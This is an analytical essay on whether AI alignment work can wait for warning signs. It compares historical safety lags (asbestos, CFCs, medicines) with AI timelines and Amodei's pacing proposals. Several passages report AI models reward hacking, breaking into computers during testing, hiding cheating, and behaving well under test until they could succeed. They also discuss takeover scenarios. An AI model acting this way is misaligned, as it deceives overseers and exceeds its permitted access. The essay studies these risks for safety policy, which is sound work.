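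When only a few people control a technology, they can agree on restraint more easily. Berg's committee could reach most of the laboratories able to do the experiments it feared. But few physicists were working on nuclear fission, too, when Leo Szilard urged colleagues in the late 1930s to keep their results secret, before anyone had built a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that found Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. Unlike the biologists, who were competing with one another for discoveries, the physicists had governments that were preparing for war.

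A small number of companies can also resist together. The European Environment Agency argues that technological monopolies in leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs prolonged the harm and discouraged alternatives. The leaded petrol industry carried out nearly all the research on its own product from 1925, when senior public health scientists first warned about it, until the 1970s. DuPont's size helped it resist limits on CFCs for more than a decade, but it also made the company's 1988 decision to stop producing them far more important.

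The last candidate is a technology that does not change. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so the results of a good trial remain useful. In software, by contrast, attackers found ways round each new defence against memory errors. Change can also give people false confidence. The agency notes that a product has often changed by the time researchers have confirmed a danger, and people assume that the new version is safe. But asbestos fibres stayed the same for a century without getting a quicker response. Aircraft changed constantly and still became much safer, because airlines and regulators investigated failures in each new generation.

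None of these causes explains the table by itself, and they probably work in combination. But eight causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only nine rows. A historian could find several combinations that fit the table equally well and would have no good way to choose between them.

### Asbestos and the "Late lessons" reports

The agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* volumes, published in 2001 and 2013, contain 34 case studies. Only five describe precautionary action, including France's early ban on a toxic paint for ships' hulls and a European ban on using some antibiotics to make farm animals grow faster. Most of the others describe warnings that people ignored or acted on late.

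Asbestos had the longest delay of these cases. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after Lucy Deane's report and 92 years after the first documented deaths. The European Environment Agency cited a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 more asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years, all from past exposure.

One reason for the long delay was that doctors identified asbestos diseases one at a time. They recognised asbestosis between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer in 1955 and mesothelioma by 1960. The agency calls this pattern "harm expansion" and also finds it in lead, tobacco and radiation. Each new disease in effect started another safety lag. A rule for one disease could leave workers at risk of the next, as Britain's dust limit did in 1969 when officials ignored cancer.

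The agency blames delays on several barriers, including opposition from powerful companies, short-term politics and scientists who wanted stronger proof than sensible policy needs. These explanations are plausible, but the collection is not well suited to testing them. Showing that corporate opposition causes long delays would require finding less of it where action was quick. But drug companies fought the bill that became the 1938 Act, DuPont fought limits on CFCs, and both hazards have fairly short lags in the table.

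In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI safety was an engineering problem that the companies building AI were well placed to solve. He added that alarm about AI was doing harm of its own. Maynard (2026), in *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, compares this view with the agency's reports. Andrew Maynard, a risk scientist, had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 do much of the work and then reviewed it. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, is itself one of the companies Huang was talking about.)

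Maynard describes the two reports as histories of technologies whose early warnings people missed, heeded or exaggerated. The reports contain all three kinds, but in very unequal numbers. They include five cases of precaution, and the exaggerated warnings come mainly from one chapter of the second volume, with none in the first.

The reports give little support to Huang's confidence in companies. They include some responsible ones, such as Johnson & Johnson, which stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before British scientists reported the ozone hole. But Johnson & Johnson only used CFCs and could switch to something else, whereas DuPont made them. However, the reports are an unfair test of an engineering approach, because they deal mostly with chemicals, radiation and damage to nature, and leave out boilers and airliners, where companies' own engineers made many of the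 improvements.

### How many alarms were false?

Huang's other point, that alarm can do harm, is easier to check. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had overreacted, and agreed with the critics in four. (The precautionary principle is the policy of acting against a serious danger before the proof is strong.)

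The cases came from interviews and published writing, mostly from a few critics' books. A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization were consulted first for this evidence.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Still uncertain | 32 |
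| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The false alarms were cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on treating food with radiation, extra planting in 1971 against a corn disease that turned out to be mild, and the 1976 swine flu campaign. In that campaign, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country after a new virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, infected soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Some officials rejected this in private because they thought distribution would take too long, and the committee never properly discussed it.

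Four out of 88 is a poor estimate of how often warnings prove false, because the list includes only warnings that critics had attacked. It leaves out undisputed warnings and those that everyone has forgotten. The count of four also excludes false alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Excluding them makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but anyone deciding whether to trust a new warning would want to count them. The study found seven real risks for every false alarm, but if all 32 uncertain cases proved to be false alarms, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks.

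The count first appeared in a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), objected that the study's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. He said, for example, that it treated a statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently but are confident that few of the 88 are genuine false alarms.

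Cox's objection casts doubt on the figure of 28, and the true number of false alarms remains uncertain. But the critics' lists still include some plain mistakes. For example, a book published in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, dismissed the destruction of the ozone layer.

### What the sample leaves out

People remember these histories partly because they ended in reform. The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, and many of its authors, such as Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had taken part in the events. AI Impacts lists 12 warning signs in six fields, and ten of them contributed to some change in policy. One of the other two is the theory that the Covid-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, which has led to no significant change in policy even though the pandemic killed millions. The list arranges events by the industry that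 activists used them against, so it omits accidents that no campaigner used.

This selection could bias the lags either way. The longest lags may belong to hazards that nobody has recognised yet, and the shortest to hazards that engineers removed without public argument and historians therefore never wrote about. Public prevention can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting computers that stored only the last two digits of the year, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People have since suggested the "millennium bug" as an example of needless precaution, although the repairs may be why so little happened.

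The dates are partly a matter of judgement. Counting from thalidomide in 1961 instead of the elixir in 1937 would cut the lag to mature practice for medicines from 33 years to 9, so a ten-year difference between two rows means little. The difference between boilers and CFCs is probably real, because no reasonable choice of dates would remove it.

The lags to mature practice seem to get shorter down the table, from about 100 years for boilers to 33 for medicines and 10 for recombinant DNA. Some of this shortening may be real, because later industries could copy earlier ones. The engineers who tested the Comet filled its cabin with water, as inspectors had done with boilers a century before, and governments could adapt existing systems of licensing and inspection. But a hazard that became evident in 1971 cannot have a completed lag of more than 55 years by 2026, so among recent hazards, only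 those that people controlled quickly have a number in the last column. The slow ones appear as "not reached". Copying also means that the nine cases are not independent, so they provide less evidence than nine separate experiments would.

Hazards can also differ too much for one to predict another. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, argues that such comparisons can still be useful. If a policy worked in one field because of something another field lacks, that is a good reason not to copy it there. The table is better suited to this kind of comparison than to forecasting a date.

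The table cannot show how often people would fail to control a hazard that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive a failure to record it. Suppose that each of 100 isolated islands adopts a technology with a one in ten chance of killing everyone there before they learn to control it. About 90 islands survive, and in each of their histories people learned in time. Even if the survivors later compare their histories, they will underestimate the danger unless they find the ruins on the other islands. This problem does not distort most of the table, since no boiler or medicine could have destroyed a whole society. It matters for larger hazards, as in Crutzen's imagined world where industry had chosen bromine instead of chlorine.

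## Can alignment work wait for warning signs?

Waiting for a warning sign is safe only if a clear one appears, the people able to act heed it, and the safety lag (the time from the sign to the first effective measure) is shorter than the time from the sign to irreparable harm. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the chance of meeting all three is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

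The earlier cases are a poor guide to how long the lag would be for AI. Their first effective measures took from one year to more than thirty, and nobody had AI systems to help.

### How far AI labour could shorten the lag

Imagine an AI hazard that would take ten years to bring under control at the ordinary pace. Three of those years go on steps that must follow one another and that nobody can hurry, such as watching a safeguard in use before trusting it, or getting several governments to agree. The other seven are research and engineering, which AI systems speed up tenfold. The lag is then

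3 + 7/10 = 3.7 years

These numbers are only an illustration, and the table varies them.

| Lag at the ordinary pace | Years that must happen in sequence | Speed-up of the rest | Resulting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 | 2 times | 6.5 years |
| 10 years | 3 | 10 times | 3.7 years |
| 10 years | 3 | 100 times | 3.1 years |
| 10 years | 1 | 10 times | 1.9 years |
| 10 years | 6 | 10 times | 6.4 years |
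| 33 years (as for medicines) | 10 | 10 times | 12.3 years |

Once AI does the other steps quickly, the slow steps take up nearly all the remaining time, so going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves less than eight months.

AI labour also speeds up the work that creates the danger. Suppose that when the warning sign appears, the best models are 12 years of ordinary work away from one that could do irreparable harm, and all but one of those years can be sped up. The safety work takes ten years at the ordinary pace, three of which can't be sped up, so it finishes two years early. At double speed, both take 6.5 years. At ten times the speed, the dangerous model arrives after 2.1 years and the safety work finishes 1.6 years too late. Waiting can therefore be a sound plan at human speed but a bad one once AI makes the work much faster, even if it helps both kinds of work equally.

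This result holds only if safety work has more slow steps than capability work. It probably does, because a developer can train a stronger model without anyone else's agreement, while laws and inspectors take time to put in place. If capability work had more slow steps, faster research would strengthen the case for waiting.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cite an estimate by METR that Anthropic is already advancing AI about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. They now expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AIs alone for research than on the best human team working without AI.

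Others expect even less time, or much more. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, by 2030. Many other people doubt such dates. Cotra (2026) suspects in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that many people who are not very worried also expect highly capable AI soon, but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If the less worried people are right, a warning sign next year could still leave decades to respond.

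The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was getting close. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out that this works only if the canaries appear well before human-level AI does.

### The case for waiting

In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 working horses, and their manure was a serious threat to public health. A planner trying to make the city's transport safe for the next generation would reasonably have worked on removing it. Cars then replaced the horses, which ended the manure problem but introduced exhaust fumes. Collisions had been a danger with horses too, but cars required new remedies, such as traffic lights and airbags.

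Alignment research done too early could be wasted in the same way. Much of it assumes that developers train a system first and release it afterwards, or that the system learns by pursuing a reward. If later systems work differently, researchers may have solved problems that no longer exist and missed the current ones.

Some early alignment work has carried over to later systems and some has not. Reward hacking turned up in a boat-racing game in 2016 and in OpenAI's agents ten years later, and a method first tested on simulated robots helped make chatbots useful. But before 2020 researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. Much of their work was philosophical argument or toy experiments, and its influence on how developers train models now is hard to see.

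Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed tripwires, thinks a slowdown a few years ago would have achieved little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the alignment of 2023 models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study the behaviour that now worries them. This is a stronger argument against slowing down in 2023 than against doing alignment research then, which Anthropic was doing.

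Rules written too early can also miss the danger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, hoping the evidence would lead to better rules later. By 2026 Amodei thought the time for binding rules had come. He proposed compulsory testing by outsiders, with government power to block a dangerous model, much as the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft.

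Companies have an interest in being regulated later, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Its weakness is that it relies on disclosure to produce the evidence in time. California's disclosure law probably did not require OpenAI to report the July intrusion, and Amodei himself worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

A broader argument for waiting is that technologies usually spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous tend to adopt new software slowly. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new trading halts. On this view, people can deal with AI's harms in the same way, and drastic measures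 against an imagined superintelligence could do more damage than the harms themselves.

This is persuasive for harms that come from widespread use. But the July intrusion happened during OpenAI's own testing, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't protect against a model that does harm before it is released.

### What Ord's argument implies now

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord published an essay with the Global Priorities Project on when to do work that reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He identified one reason for working later and four for working sooner.

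The reason to wait is that a distant danger is hard to see clearly, so early researchers may work on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

The first reason to start early is course setting. It is more useful to learn that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction before people have spent years going that way. The second is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or gaining political influence, because a person who does this early has longer to use it. The third is growth, which means using today's labour to bring in more labour later. Ord suggested that one hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of later work.

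The fourth is serial depth. Some research has stages that must be done in order, just as builders cannot start on a skyscraper's tenth floor until the ninth is standing. Ord was least sure about this one, because examples from business suggested a head start of two years at most. Serial depth corresponds to the three years in the worked example that nobody could hurry. If those three years were two, the lag would be 2.8 years.

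Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and recruitment, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He allowed for some early research, because it could show whether a risk was real and attract serious scientists to the field.

That advice was reasonable in 2014, when the median expert in a survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Ord was planning for a horizon of 25 to 35 years. Twelve years have passed, and many forecasts are earlier than 2040. Researchers can also study models that already cheat and break into computers. Nearsightedness is now a much weaker reason to wait, at least for anyone who expects the dangerous systems to resemble today's.

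### Will people recognise the sign?

Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that people would keep putting off alignment work whatever warning signs they saw. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw aliens due to land on Earth in 30 years, sensible people wouldn't wait until the aliens were closer to start preparing. Anyone who did want to wait should at least have a schedule of what work would start when, and Yudkowsky had seen no such schedule for AI.

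Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would notice in time. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

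Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong. He grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right, but argues that it felt the same to them whether they were right or wrong. That makes an expert's confidence weak evidence in either direction, but the argument does not show that the danger is near.

His other argument, which he calls the "law of continued failure", is that an organisation that ignores an obvious danger is unlikely to become competent when the next sign appears. The steamboat laws support this only in part, because Congress followed its weak Act of 1838 with a much better one 14 years later. Institutions can improve after failing, but with AI they may not have that long.

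Grace, who doubts that a single alarm is necessary, points out that people have acted on other risks without one, including recombinant DNA and the ozone layer. She also suggests that people could build alarms deliberately. For instance, companies and governments could agree in advance which test result would make them stop a training run. One reader of her essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster, citing the response to Covid-19 as a counterexample. Grace's two cases are real, but in each a small number of laboratories or companies controlled the technology.

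The July intrusion tested this disagreement. Amodei says it was one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. The other was how much AI had begun to speed up AI research. His statement and the AI employees' letter show more agreement than one would expect from Yudkowsky's essay. But Congress has still not passed a law, and Amodei acknowledges that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

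### Signs that mislead or disappear

Even if everyone notices a warning sign, they may not learn from it how to fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI with Apollo 1, the American spacecraft that caught fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, killing three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without ever finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

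This description was fair when it was written in August 2025, but it is now a little too harsh. Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for the causes of their models' break-ins, though neither has yet identified a cause as specific as a worn wire.

People may also draw the wrong lesson. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, a company might argue that it needed to build stronger AI quickly to defend everyone. *If Anyone Builds It* also notes that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which was largely unconnected to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock tends to help whichever plan is ready, as the elixir deaths helped the American drug bill in 1938.

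Worse, the warning sign might never appear. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A model clever enough to do irreparable harm might also be clever enough to behave well until it could succeed. One recent model nearly always considered whether it was in an alignment test, and OpenAI once accidentally trained another to cheat without disclosing that it was cheating.

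However, AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so a model might well try something harmful before it can hide it. OpenAI's agents, for example, discussed their break-in on a message board that staff could read. Developers also replace their models often, which leaves each one little time to carry out a long-term plan. Warning signs are most likely while models are capable enough to cause trouble but not yet good at concealing it. If the signs later stop, developers may have solved the problem, or the models may have become better at hiding it.

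### A danger to the people in charge

Boilers and medicines may be the wrong comparison for AI. A politician in the 1830s could delay a steamboat law with little fear of dying as a result, but a bad enough AI disaster would kill politicians along with everyone else. Leaders who understood this would have a strong personal reason to act before any disaster, as they would if a hostile power were preparing to invade. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish them.

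The histories partly support this. Radiologists and biologists acted early against dangers to themselves, and a senator's death in a 1935 plane crash helped bring about a reform of aviation law. If many politicians have not looked closely at AI, explaining it to them could work faster than waiting for people to die.

But nuclear weapons are also the best evidence against the argument. The two governments could not agree on how to disarm, and each built thousands of warheads because it feared the other's. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders wanted the weapon more once they understood it could kill them, because the immediate danger seemed to be a rival getting it first. Many people think about AI the same way. Amodei, for example, argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states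 build powerful AI before they do.

Leaders would respond differently to a shared danger if they believed that the AI itself might turn on whoever built it, because winning the race would then not protect them. Few governments act as if they believe this. The Covid-19 pandemic put a British prime minister in intensive care and an American president in hospital, yet it led to little new control over the riskiest virus research. The argument for an early response therefore depends on persuading leaders that AI could turn on its builders, which may itself require a warning sign.

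### Buying more time

Pacing addresses the third condition by lengthening the time between the sign and irreparable harm. Amodei proposed it in September 2026 and set out details that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to hold back dangerous models. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version before any law requires it.

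Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the longest delay those 14 days could produce. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and all progress halts during each wait, the delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. With a 60-day wait, it is 360 days.

Progress would continue, however. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The delay is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own estimates for two earlier milestones.

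| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock, and the other two come from Lifland. Both sources rely on the same group's modelling, so neither confirms the other. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain. He also makes the generous assumption that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

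Amodei hopes that pacing could provide an extra year or two. In the worked example, the safety work finished 1.6 years too late, and 126 days would make up only about a fifth of that. People can still do useful work during a wait. Outsiders could finish some of METR's proposed investigations in 60 to 90 days, but very few in 14.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei considers this delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both can be right, because a delay can set one company back substantially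 against its competitors while barely changing when the danger arrives.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research soon while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström goes further and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals do not.

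Slowing down has downsides too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slower AI industry might delay other cures. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent just 1% of those deaths, a delay of 126 days would cause about 200,000 deaths. As with the drug lag, nobody could identify the victims. But more than eight billion people are alive, so on these invented figures, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 40,000.

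A more serious objection is that slowing down might not lower that chance. If only careful companies wait, the less careful ones catch up. Alignment researchers also learn most from the strongest models, so delaying those models could delay safety work too. Amodei thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian government might then get ahead. But he also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

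A waiting period answers the second objection better than a halt to training does, because alignment researchers could study the new model throughout the wait. The proposal only bars using the model to make later ones more capable. A waiting period answers the first objection only if every leading company has to obey it.

### What can wait and what cannot

Some alignment work is better done late. A rule that sets the pass mark for a particular test will be out of date once models can recognise the test. A fix for one model's habit of cheating may be useless for the next model. In both cases, the nearsightedness Ord describes is a good reason to wait until the details are clear.

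Measurement cannot wait for warning signs, because nobody can collect the data afterwards. If companies do not record how often their models break rules in ordinary use in 2026, researchers in 2028 will have no earlier figures to compare with their own. Scientists could easily recognise the ozone hole because they had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay for almost thirty years.

Training people also takes time, and AI labour may not shorten it. After 1962, American drug researchers needed most of a decade to learn how to run controlled trials. Inspectors will need to practise on real training records from AI companies, and a government that starts recruiting after a disaster will have to compete with those companies for the same few experts. Trained people remain useful even if the danger differs from the one they expected, which is why Ord thought general skills were safer to build early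 than specialised research.

Governments can also draft laws in advance and leave the details open, so that they can quickly add a missing clause after a disaster, as Congress did in 1938. A draft AI law could settle who may inspect a company and who may order it to stop a training run, and leave the technical limits for later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar proposal from RAND, an American research organisation. Because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go, RAND wants the United States to keep its options open by spending money now on things such as tools for checking that countries are complying with an agreement, expertise in regulation, and emergency plans.

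Some alignment research belongs with these preparations, especially research on how to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. Every later safety measure depends on an answer, and the work may have several stages that researchers must do one after another. In the worked example, if people finished the three years of slow work before the sign appeared, AI systems could do the remaining seven years of work in about eight months.
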